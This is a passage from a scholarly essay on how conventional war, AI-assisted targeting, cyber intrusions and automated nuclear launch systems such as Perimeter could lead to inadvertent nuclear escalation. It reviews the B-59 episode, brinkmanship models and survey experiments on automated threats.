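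On 24 October the Navy set out a procedure for making submarines surface. American ships would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and any submarine that heard them should surface heading east. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine captains later said it never reached them. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the men below. Those men had spent almost four weeks in boats unfit for tropical waters, and one crewman's diary describes broken equipment, rashes and severe weight loss.

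B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October because its batteries were exhausted. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was on board and described the encounter in a 1997 talk, which the National Security Archive published in English in 2022. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, powerful searchlights, more than 300 cannon shells and destroyers cutting across the submarine's path. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded and at first could not understand what was happening.

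Accounts of the next few minutes conflict. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and was not aboard B-59, said that Savitsky thought war had started. In Ketov's account, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept unit, put the outburst earlier, recalling that Savitsky calmed down after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer and only then decided to surface. Arkhipov avoided the question, saying only that a captain in Savitsky's position could have dived by instinct and then believed himself to be at war.

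All of Posen's causes were present. The Navy meant its signals to be harmless, the message explaining them got lost, and crews trained to hunt submarines pressed B-59 hard without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The risk was that an exhausted captain would act on his own judgement, which differs somewhat from the danger Posen described. The torpedo was not part of the Soviet second-strike capability, and nobody in Moscow feared losing the nuclear deterrent because of what happened to B-59. The episode is therefore good evidence that a navy can corner a nuclear-armed vessel without realising it, but weak evidence about what a government would do if it started to lose its radars or missiles.

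### Satellites and radars with two jobs

In Posen's examples, the conventional fighting took place near the nuclear forces. Acton (2018) argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that distance no longer gives much protection, because non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach satellites and other command and sensing systems far from the battlefield, many of which serve both conventional and nuclear missions. "Entanglement" is the general term for such links. A Carnegie Endowment volume by Russian and Chinese researchers also applies it to missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead, and to bases shared by nuclear and conventional forces.

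Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attack" for a strike on a dual-use system that is meant to gain an advantage in a conventional war but also weakens the other side's nuclear command. He thinks such attacks are becoming more likely and more harmful. Anti-satellite, cyber and precision weapons have improved, and China, Russia and the United States all have doctrines that envisage attacking command systems. The American nuclear command system also relies more on dual-use equipment than it once did, and has fewer backups because governments cut costs after the Cold War.

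A system can also gain a second role when an adversary acquires a new weapon. Ground radars for detecting ballistic missiles would mostly miss long-range hypersonic gliders, which fly lower, but early-warning satellites could detect them at launch. If the United States deployed such gliders with conventional warheads, Russia's warning satellites would become useful for conventional defence, which would give the United States a reason to attack them.

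Acton describes three ways in which an attack on dual-use systems could lead to nuclear use:

- **Crisis instability:** the victim fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them.
- **Misinterpreted warning:** the victim takes a conventional strike on its sensors for preparation for a nuclear attack.
- **The damage-limitation window:** the United States plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can if nuclear war begins. If it expected to lose the sensors it needs for this, it might fear that the opportunity was about to close.

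The damage-limitation window could cause escalation even if American leaders understood why China or Russia was attacking their satellites. Acton later added that he did not think a damage-limitation campaign could deprive either country of its second-strike capability. He argued that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not realise how badly it would work.

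### A war between the United States and China

Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, applied this reasoning to a war in which the United States attacked Chinese missiles, submarines, air defences and command systems. This would threaten part of China's ability to retaliate, and Chinese leaders at war would probably be especially pessimistic about the threat. They might reasonably fear that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces by conventional means or preparing a nuclear strike. Talmadge thinks China might then use a few nuclear weapons to gain a military advantage or to coerce the United States. The Pentagon has accepted part of the argument. According to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the Pentagon acknowledged in its 2019 report on China that attacks on command centres for conventional missiles could degrade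 nuclear command and create pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them.

Kroenig and Massa call this pressure a false dilemma. A state whose nuclear forces are under attack can negotiate, surrender, fight on conventionally, send its submarines to sea or move its missiles into tunnels. Using nuclear weapons against a country with secure submarines would be worse than any of these, because it would invite the attack the state was trying to avoid. In the first-strike model described earlier, American bombing may raise q, China's estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack, but L stays close to 100 because China could not destroy enough American weapons. If L is 98, China should strike first only if it is more than 98% sure that a nuclear attack is coming.

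This is a strong argument against a large Chinese first strike, but Talmadge is concerned with limited use meant to frighten the United States into stopping. Kroenig and Massa reply that a limited strike coerces only because a bigger one may follow, and that a state with a vulnerable arsenal can't make that threat convincing. Yet China would not lose all its missiles at once. If it had half of them left and was losing more each day, its threat would be more convincing then than a week later, which would give it a reason to strike soon.

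Kroenig and Massa also calculate that a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour and detected 100 kilometres away leaves about six minutes to react, which is too little time to identify it, decide and launch. This calculation addresses fear of a single aircraft well, but not the gradual loss of forces over weeks of war. Their observation that China lacked a robust early-warning system is also out of date. The Pentagon now thinks China could detect incoming missiles in time for a counterstrike, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. Acton warned in 2019 that if China planned to launch under attack, American strikes on its warning systems could make it fear losing its forces.

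The historical record slightly favours the sceptics. Kroenig and Massa point out that nuclear-capable American bombers fought Soviet pilots over Korea, that India bombed Pakistani positions in 1999 with the main aircraft in its airborne nuclear force, and that the United States wrecked Iraq's command system in 1991 without provoking Saddam Hussein to use chemical weapons. They concede that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers, or a case in which dual-use weapons could plausibly have disarmed a nuclear power.

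Most specialists who have written about a war between the United States and China think nuclear use is unlikely. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, published in *International Security*, examined use-it-or-lose-it pressure, unauthorised or accidental use, and damage limitation, and judged the overall risk "extremely low". The retired American admiral Dennis Blair had put the odds of a nuclear exchange "somewhere between nil and zero", and he repeated in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that they were very small. Talmadge (2018) thinks a war is more likely to go nuclear than most analysts believe, but the same essay, reprinted in Al Majalla as *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, calls the risk "not high in absolute terms". The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and neither can measure the probability.

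Chinese strategists seem to agree with Blair. The World (2019) reports that the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and M. Taylor Fravel interviewed 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community and found that they thought a conventional war was very unlikely to turn nuclear. They reasoned that a nuclear war could not stay limited, because after one nuclear explosion both sides would have strong incentives to escalate quickly. That belief should make China very reluctant to use a nuclear weapon first. But leaders who think a conventional war is safe may fight it more boldly and may not notice when their opponent has started to worry.

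The risk of spillover may prevent wars. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* uses a formal model to argue that where deterrence depends on the harm war would do to the challenger, nuclear danger lets a defender rely on weaker conventional forces, though in other cases the defender may need stronger ones. Kroenig and Massa note that China may keep its nuclear and conventional missiles together to make the United States hesitate to attack either.

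China therefore looks unlikely to launch a deliberate strike to avoid losing its arsenal. A threatened state would more likely raise its alert level, disperse its weapons or delegate authority to launch them. Kroenig and Massa accept that these steps could plausibly increase the risk of an accident. They would also put more officers in Savitsky's position.

### Targeting software and nuclear assets

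These arguments don't depend on AI, but AI could affect several steps in the sequence they describe. SIPRI's 2025 paper therefore concentrates on AI outside nuclear systems, and Johnson examines each of Posen's causes. Both rely mostly on theory.

Escalation could start with target selection. Suppose a program ranks enemy sites by how much their loss would hurt the enemy's conventional operations. A command centre that serves many units and a radar that covers a large area will both score highly, but such sites are also the most likely to serve nuclear forces. The program will recommend them unless somebody has specified which sites are dual-use and how much weight to give this. SIPRI warns that opaque systems can hide important context from the people who act on their recommendations. There is good evidence that nuclear and conventional assets are mixed together, but no publicly known case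 of targeting software selecting a nuclear-related site by mistake. Software could also reduce the danger by checking every target against a protected list, which a tired officer may forget to do.

A faster air campaign would make it more dangerous for planners to overlook targets that also serve nuclear forces. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of targets serve nuclear forces and planners have failed to mark a fifth of these, one target in 500 is an unmarked nuclear asset. An air force that hits 50 targets a day will strike one every ten days on average, which leaves time for the enemy to warn it and for planners to correct their list. At 500 targets a day, it will strike one every day. Even if better software halved the number of unmarked assets, it would still strike one every two days. AI could therefore make each targeting decision more accurate but the campaign as a whole more dangerous.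 The Pentagon's experience with Project Maven gives some evidence that AI speeds up targeting, but whether a faster campaign would frighten an enemy into nuclear use is conjecture. Leaders can also order a slower campaign if advisers explain the risk to them.

Autonomous vehicles raise a problem closer to that of 1962. A navy might send underwater drones to follow enemy attack submarines, and the drones might follow a missile submarine by mistake. Even if they never fired, the other side might think they were locating its deterrent in order to destroy it. SIPRI argues more generally that autonomy in systems capable of attacking nuclear forces could create pressure to act first. If the drones lost contact with their controllers, nobody could call them off or explain what they were doing. On B-59, according to Ketov, the crisis ended because Arkhipov recognised the American signals and the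 submarine could signal back. But an uncrewed vehicle has no captain who might fire out of fear, and a navy that lost one would have less reason to retaliate. No incident has yet shown which effect is larger.

The enemy's beliefs about AI also matter. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often citing outdated or inaccurate projections of its budgets and development. Some worry that AI-guided American weapons could overwhelm China's air defences and leave commanders too little time to respond. These writings are better evidence than the scenarios because they come from people in a nuclear-armed state, although the leaders who would decide may not share the analysts' published fears.

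Johnson's argument about the fog of war is less convincing. He suggests that AI-generated disinformation could confuse leaders or push them towards escalation, and cites the false stories and doctored images that circulated after a terrorist bombing in Kashmir in 2019. A shorter version for the Modern War Institute makes the stronger claim that disinformation, deception and misperception caused the near-conflict. But the bombing killed about 40 Indian paramilitary police during an election season, so India had strong reasons to retaliate even without false stories.

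The war in Ukraine is the closest real test. SIPRI says that Ukraine has several times used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Under entanglement theory, these are some of the most dangerous targets to attack with conventional weapons, yet Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. Its revised 2024 doctrine, however, added drones to the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use, so the strikes may have contributed to a lower declared threshold. The case is reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear first strike to follow. Russia would find it much harder to stay calm if American weapons did the same damage.

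### Intruders in nuclear command systems

Cyberattacks on NC3 combine most of these problems. Acton warns that the victim may mistake espionage for preparation for a destructive attack. An intruder who breaks into a network to read messages may be able to use the same access later to block or alter them. A government that finds hostile code in its command system during a war can't easily tell whether the intruder meant to spy or to attack. It may also have to wonder what other code it hasn't found, whereas the damage to a bombed radar is visible.

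An attacker may enter a nuclear system without meaning to. In SIPRI's example, a state uses AI in a sophisticated attack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Johnson adds that a third party could stage such an attack and let the victim blame its main rival. He also finds that Chinese analysts are acutely aware that their nuclear command could be vulnerable, while Russian strategists seem calmer and treat information warfare as a continuation of peacetime politics. An operation that Moscow considered routine might therefore alarm Beijing or Washington.

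Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame with 580 players to test how people respond to such vulnerabilities. Each group of players led a state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some groups learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability, some had an exploit (a means of breaking into the rival's system), some had both and some had neither. Comparing the groups let the researchers separate the effect of fear from the effect of opportunity.

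Vulnerability did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons before losing them, which supports Kroenig and Massa. The exploit was more dangerous, because groups that had one tended to trust it and to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Vulnerability did encourage some groups to delegate or automate launch authority, which could lead to accidental use. People may be bolder in a game than in office, but the design gives stronger evidence about cause and effect than a single scripted scenario.

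These results matter more as AI makes exploits easier to find. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had no human help, but they faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access. The institute did not test nuclear command systems, which differ greatly from company networks. But if more states acquire exploits against each other's command systems, the wargame suggests that the main danger will be an attacker's overconfidence that the exploit will work.

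### Protecting dual-use systems

Acton thinks the most practical remedies are those a state can adopt alone. A senior official could be responsible for checking war plans and purchases for the risk of incidental attacks, and officers could learn that an enemy who strikes a dual-use satellite may have only conventional aims. The equivalent for targeting software is a list of sites that need a senior officer's approval, with a record of how confident analysts are about each. Kroenig and Massa object to going further and ruling out attacks on all dual-use systems, because Russia and China rely on them so heavily that the United States would have to spare a large part of the enemy's forces. They would rather warn rivals to expect these attacks and leave them to separate their nuclear and conventional systems, which would be expensive.

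Agreements would be harder. Acton has proposed a ban on testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude and a norm against any cyber interference with command systems, but he admits that both would be hard to define and enforce. Even exchanging lists of protected sites would give states a reason to be dishonest, because an honest list would tell the enemy where a state's nuclear command posts were and imply that its other command posts were fair targets. But if the state listed every command post it had, the enemy would have a reason to ignore the list.

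## Threats that raise the risk of war, and threats handed to machines

Governments mostly try to prevent false alarms, lost submarines and conventional attacks that spill over into nuclear war, but they can also exploit the danger. A government that lets a crisis grow more dangerous may frighten its rival into giving way, a strategy called brinkmanship. Schelling worked out its logic to explain how nuclear weapons could influence disputes in which no sane leader would use them.

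### Why a threat of mutual suicide is hard to believe

Suppose Russia seizes a town in Estonia, and the United States threatens to destroy Moscow unless the troops leave. Russia could destroy New York in reply, so if the troops stay, an American president would do better to lose the town than to carry out the threat. Russian leaders know this. In the deterrence inequality p × C > G, the harm C is enormous, but p, the chance that the president carries out the threat, is close to zero. The French president Charles de Gaulle raised this problem when he asked whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

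A state's threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own cities is relatively easy to believe, because a state that has lost its cities has less left to protect. Threats are least believable in compellence, which means making an opponent do something or undo what it has done, rather than deterring it from acting. An opponent who complies has visibly given in, and people tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

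In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) divide scholars into sceptics and believers. The sceptics include the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence in statistics and case studies that nuclear weapons help with anything beyond self-defence. One of their main examples is Pakistan's failure to keep the heights near Kargil in 1999. The believers think that states can make nuclear threats credible in other ways, and most of them start from Schelling.

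### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling argued that a state can threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war, instead of threatening to start one. In his analogy, a chain ties two climbers together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one can dance on the loose gravel near the edge, and the other may give in before somebody slips. Schelling thought the purest real example was a fighter pilot "buzzing" another aircraft, because neither pilot wants a collision but both know that one could happen.

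The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example of a threat that raises the risk of war. The American naval quarantine created the possibility that ships would exchange fire, though it did not threaten Moscow with destruction. The danger grew when an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Khrushchev then agreed to withdraw the missiles, but fear does not explain the whole outcome, because Kennedy had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

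A simple calculation gives the amount of risk that a target will bear. Let V be what the target gains by holding out instead of conceding, D its loss in a nuclear war, and r the chance that holding out leads to war. Conceding is worth 0. If the target holds out and there is no war, the other side gives up and the target gets V. Holding out is therefore worth (1 − r)V − rD on average, and the target should resist only if this is positive, which means

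r < V / (V + D).

The right-hand side is the target's critical risk. If V is 10 and D is 1,000, the critical risk is 10/1,010, or just under 1%. The target would not believe a threat of certain war, but it would concede to a credible threat that carried a 1% risk of war.

The coercer runs the same risk, so it has a critical risk too. If its stake is 20, it can bear a risk of up to about 2%. Any risk between 1% and 2% would then make the target concede and still be worthwhile for the coercer. If both sides would lose equally in a war, the side that cares more about the dispute can outlast the other, even with a smaller arsenal. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that the nuclear balance also matters, because a state that could destroy many of its enemy's weapons would suffer less in a war. In the formula, cutting D from 1,000 to 400 raises the critical risk for a stake of 10 from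 1% to 2.4%. If AI made missiles easier to find, it could therefore embolden a state in a crisis long before a disarming strike became possible. Other scholars dispute the evidence that superior arsenals win crises.

However, nobody can set the risk of war to 1.5% or measure it afterwards. During the war in Ukraine, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russian lines in the south collapsed. A leader cannot tell from such rough estimates whether a further step is safe.

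Risk also accumulates over a standoff. Suppose each day carries a 0.5% chance of war, and each side expects the other to give way tomorrow. Both may think another day is worth the risk, because the risk they have already survived no longer counts. After ten days they will have run a total risk of about 5%, which neither would have accepted at the start.

AI could raise the risk of war in any confrontation. For example, autonomous vessels might collide, or software might mistake an exercise for an attack. If both sides recognise the added risk, they may back down sooner. If neither does, leaders will take steps that are more dangerous than they think, and they will gain no leverage from the extra danger because the other side doesn't know about it.

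### When resolve is private

If each side knew the other's critical risk, brinkmanship would hardly ever be dangerous, because the less resolved side would see that it was going to lose and would concede at once. Robert Powell built formal models in the 1980s to examine what happens when each side knows its own resolve but can only guess at the other's.

In a simplified example, the coercer's stake is 20 and either side would lose 1,000 in a war, so the coercer's critical risk is about 2%. The target's stake is 5 with probability two-thirds and 30 with probability one-third, and only the target knows which. Its critical risk is therefore either 0.5% or 2.9%. With full information, the coercer would leave the resolute target alone and the irresolute one would concede immediately, so there would be no risk of war in either case.

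Without that information, the coercer might create a 1% risk of war. The target concedes two times out of three, and the coercer gains 20. Otherwise the target resists, and the coercer runs a 1% chance of losing 1,000 before it gives up. Its average gain is 13.3 − 3.3 = 10, so the threat is worth making. The chance of war is about 1 in 300, although neither side wants a war and both have calculated correctly.

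Private information also makes it possible to bluff. If the coercer starts with a smaller risk, an irresolute target may resist, hoping the coercer will think it is resolute and stop. In Powell's models, the more resolved state therefore doesn't always win, and crises can continue past the point where one side would have conceded with full information. Better intelligence about what a rival wants could reduce this danger. But a confident, wrong assessment would increase it, because a coercer that thinks its target is irresolute has more reason to push.

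### Leaders still have to choose

In the climbers' analogy, both climbers fall if one slips, but a collision at sea doesn't launch any missiles. Pauly and McDermott, two American political scientists, objected in 2022 that theorists of brinkmanship treat escalation after an accident as automatic, when a leader still has to decide how to respond. They compare an accident to a fall onto a ledge, from which the climber can climb back up or jump.

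This objection divides the risk into two probabilities. If a is the chance of a serious incident and b is the chance that a leader responds to it with nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear war is r = a × b. A crisis with a 10% chance of an incident and a 10% chance of a nuclear response has a 1% risk of nuclear war. A perfectly rational leader facing an enemy with a secure second-strike capability would never choose nuclear war, so b would be zero and Schelling's threat would have no force. Powell had made this point in 1985, writing that the threat "relies on a particular irrational act", which he concluded was implausible.

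Pauly and McDermott think it is plausible because leaders are human. They describe three sources of chance:

- **Accidents:** a collision or an unauthorised shot creates a situation that the leader didn't choose but must respond to.
- **Self-control:** fear, anger or humiliation may overwhelm a leader's judgement, or a false alarm may mislead it.
- **Control of others:** a subordinate with advance authority may fire, or the enemy may escalate a limited war.

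In the first two cases, and usually in the third, a person still decides, and the coercer gains leverage because its rival can't be sure that person will stay calm. Some well-documented biases make this worse. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may underestimate a. They also tend to see an adversary as more unified than it is, so they may mistake an accident for an order from the top, which raises b. McDermott (2026) adds that AI and hypersonic missiles make misperception more likely and put leaders under more time pressure.

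The objection is persuasive as a correction to Schelling, but it's hard to test. Kennedy did not retaliate when the U-2 went down over Cuba, while Japanese leaders attacked Pearl Harbor knowing it was a desperate gamble. A theory based on the variety of human temperaments is consistent with both decisions but could not easily have predicted either. Pauly and McDermott allow one exception to their claim that leaders must choose: a doomsday machine built in advance. Such a machine would make b close to 1, so a 10% chance of an incident that triggers it would mean a 10% chance of nuclear war.

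### Throwing away the steering wheel

The usual model of commitment is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A drives on** | 10, −10 | −1,000, −1,000 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. With these numbers, A should swerve if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that B will drive on. But A can win by visibly throwing its steering wheel out of the window. Once A has given up the option to swerve, B has to choose between losing 10 by swerving and losing 1,000 by driving on, so B swerves.

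The tactic works only if B sees A throw the wheel away, believes that A has no spare, and can still steer. If both drivers throw their wheels away at the same moment, they crash, even though each followed the advice.

States can use partial versions of this tactic by delegating launch authority to officers, putting weapons on hair-trigger alert, or making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that in each case a person still has to press the button and may refuse. A computer would not refuse unless programmed to. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's remark that a computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". People would still have to build the machine, switch it on and choose not to use any override it had.

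A machine that may fire by mistake is a less effective threat than the steering-wheel analogy suggests. The target compares the chance of nuclear use if it crosses the line with the chance if it doesn't. If the machine would fire in 30% of cases when the target crosses and never otherwise, the target can avoid the whole 30% risk by holding back. If the machine would also fire in 25% of cases when the target holds back, doing so reduces the risk by only five percentage points. False alarms make the machine more frightening but less useful as a threat, unless the target expects backing down to get the machine switched off.

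### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built something close to a doomsday machine in the 1980s. Its official name was Perimeter, and it is widely known as Dead Hand. Soviet leaders would activate it in a crisis if they feared that an attack might kill them before they could order retaliation. It then went through a sequence of steps:

1. A network of sensors looked for the radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause.
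2. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked.
3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker.
4. If the officer went ahead, special rockets would take off and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces as they flew.

People therefore had a role both in activating the system and in the bunker. Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, write that a loss of contact leads to the launch of the transmitting rockets, without mentioning the officer or the explosion sensors. Schwartz and Horowitz include both and call the system semi-autonomous. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) also describes officers in the bunker, and says the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version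 but did not build it. Nobody knows whether the officers would have obeyed. They would have had clear instructions, but also a chance to consider what retaliation would achieve.

Perimeter relied on fixed rules and did not need machine learning. The requirement for an explosion protected it from the most common kind of false alarm. The satellite error that Petrov dealt with in 1983 could not have triggered it, since nothing had exploded. An accidental or terrorist explosion might have triggered it, but only if the leaders had already activated the system and then lost contact with it.

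Perimeter's purpose was defensive, and it may have made crises safer. A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen after his death has less need to launch on warning. The system could have reassured Soviet leaders even if American officials had never heard of it. But it could hardly deter an American attack on the leadership unless American planners knew that retaliation would follow anyway, and the Soviet government kept the system secret. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it.

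### The case for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States consider a system of its own in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. Their central concern is what they call attack-time compression. Bombers in the 1950s took hours to arrive, whereas a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might take six minutes from launch to impact. Stealthy cruise missiles could arrive undetected. A president might then have no time to decide.

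In their 2019 article, Lowther and McGiffin consider three traditional solutions. The United States could build forces that could survive a surprise attack, for example by putting its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles near its rivals to put them under the same time pressure, in the hope that they would negotiate. The fourth option is an AI system that detects an attack, picks a response from a list the president has already approved, and directs the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI is "no panacea" and that nobody can train a system on repeated nuclear wars as programmers trained one on games of Go. They also leave open which of the four the United States should choose.

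In the 2024 version, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers soon after taking office and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would analyse warning data faster than today's equipment and remind the president which response he had preferred. In automatic mode, the system would itself match incoming weapons to the nearest scenario and authorise the chosen response. Several algorithms of different designs would have to produce the same assessment each time, and a person would step in if they did not. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary that he had done so.

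The preparation part of this plan is sensible and doesn't depend on automatic launch. Lowther and McGiffin note that presidents don't take part in exercises that rehearse nuclear decisions. A president who had thought through his options in peacetime would probably choose better in a crisis, whatever software he used.

The case for automatic mode is much weaker. It rests partly on the claim that warning time has shrunk, but O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet?* that the new Russian weapons change little. A hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary long-range missile over a long flight, so it leaves more time to decide, although its exact target is harder to predict. The underwater drone Poseidon can threaten ports but can't reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. American submarines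 at sea would survive all these attacks. Someone must still be able to give them an order, and for this O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, refuelling the president's aircraft in flight, or sealed letters like those on British submarines.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, was struck by the proposal's similarity to the Soviet system, Perimeter. But the two systems have different triggers, which greatly affects the danger of error. Perimeter waited for a nuclear explosion, whereas the American system in automatic mode would launch on warning of incoming weapons, with no person to doubt the warning. O'Brien adds that data in a crisis are ambiguous, adversaries try to falsify them, and conventional attacks may already have destroyed some sensors. Requiring several algorithms to agree would give little protection if their errors were correlated.

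Even a very good system would carry a noticeable risk. If automatic mode triggered falsely on only 0.01% of days, leaving it on for a 30-day crisis would create a 0.3% chance of an unprovoked nuclear launch. For a state with a stake of 10 and a war loss of 1,000, this is almost a third of the total risk worth running.

An adversary that doesn't know about the system can't be deterred by it, so Lowther and McGiffin want the president to announce when it is on. But a bluffing government could make the same announcement. To prove its claim, a government would have to show the adversary how the system works, which might reveal how to deceive it or break into it. Publishing the planned responses would also let an enemy design an attack that would trigger only the mildest one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a state could test the system publicly, stake its leaders' reputation on it, or stay deliberately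 vague. They think even some belief that the system is on could add to its credibility.

A switch that lets the president return to manual mode makes the system safer but weakens the commitment, because the president can still back out. This matters little for deterring a nuclear attack on the United States, since an enemy already has good reason to think that surviving Americans would retaliate, and the machine is there in case they can't. The switch is a much bigger problem for coercion, because the target may doubt that any leader would leave it alone as war approached.

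In the first-strike model, automatic retaliation would both reduce and increase an enemy's incentive to strike first. It would reduce the incentive by making an attack on the leadership pointless, which raises L, the loss the enemy would suffer even if it struck first. It would increase the incentive by raising q, because the enemy would have to allow for an unintended launch. Perimeter's design favours the first effect, while a system that fires on warning produces much more of the second.

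### Three experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz turned from studying defence to studying aggression, and asked whether automation would make an attacker's nuclear threats more effective. They first reported their experiments in the working paper *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), and the journal *International Organization* published the revised version in January 2026.

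Respondents read about an invented crisis set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that the United Kingdom has promised to defend. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that the order is real, and in the second they also confirm that the system is on. Russia is a fairly realistic choice because it has made nuclear threats, has built Perimeter and, unlike the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom,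 has not pledged to keep humans in control.

Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, which measures the threat's credibility. They then rated their support for crossing it on a seven-point scale, which measures the threat's effectiveness. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use one by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

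| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 UK citizens | About 1,060 UK citizens | 117 UK Members of Parliament (MPs) |
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Explicit threats each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Up 12.3 points | Significantly up | 39.1% against 38.5%, not significant |
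| Effect on willingness to cross the line | Significantly down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived chance of a mistake | Up more than 13 points | Significantly up | 28.2% against 26.3%, not significant |

In Study 1, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about Putin's own decision. Even so, overall support for crossing it was 42–47%. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make respondents see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament. They found no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because an ordinary nuclear threat had already caused most of the possible shift in opinion.

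Study 2 softened the wording by removing the statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. That statement had emphasised the contrast and ruled out an override. Without it, automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs showed the opposite pattern. They thought the automated threat was no more likely to lead to nuclear use, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less certain of their estimate for the machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more readily for backing down from an unprecedented machine than from another of Putin's threats. The first explanation works only if the MPs also disliked uncertainty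 for its own sake, because under the critical-risk formula a vaguer estimate with the same average gives the same decision. The second fits the figures without that assumption, but none of the reported questions tested it.

The published numbers also raise doubts about how the effect works. In Study 1, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use about equally whether or not NATO crossed the line. Among MPs, crossing the line added 12.2 points to the perceived risk under Putin's control and 10.9 points under the machine's. On average, respondents did not think restraint would protect them any better against the machine than against Putin. If they still became less willing to fight, they probably dreaded the machine or hoped that conceding would get it switched off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could itself make a target back down, but this works only if backing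 down removes the danger.

The journal version differs little in substance from the working paper. It gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the nine-point difference among MPs, compared with about 0.01 in the working paper. Both are statistically significant by the usual standard, but nine points in a group of 117 is only about ten people, and the difference on the full seven-point scale was only 0.18. Each MP also read both threats and could see how they differed, which may have suggested the expected answer. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research showing that such designs rarely distort results much.

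The journal version also moves a useful comparison into a footnote and appendix. Respondents first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, 35% of those in Study 1 thought nuclear use was more likely than not if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34.3% to about 39%. Making the threat explicit, which doesn't require a government to build anything, changed MPs' estimates more than automating it did.

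These experiments can show how wording changes people's answers, because respondents were randomly assigned which version they read, or read first. They are much weaker evidence about a real crisis. The British respondents in 2023 and 2024 faced no danger, had no classified information or advisers, and could not negotiate or look for a way to disable the system. Most importantly, they did not have to judge whether the machine existed. A real government would have to assess an unverifiable claim by an adversary with strong reasons to lie, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubt could make the threat less effective.

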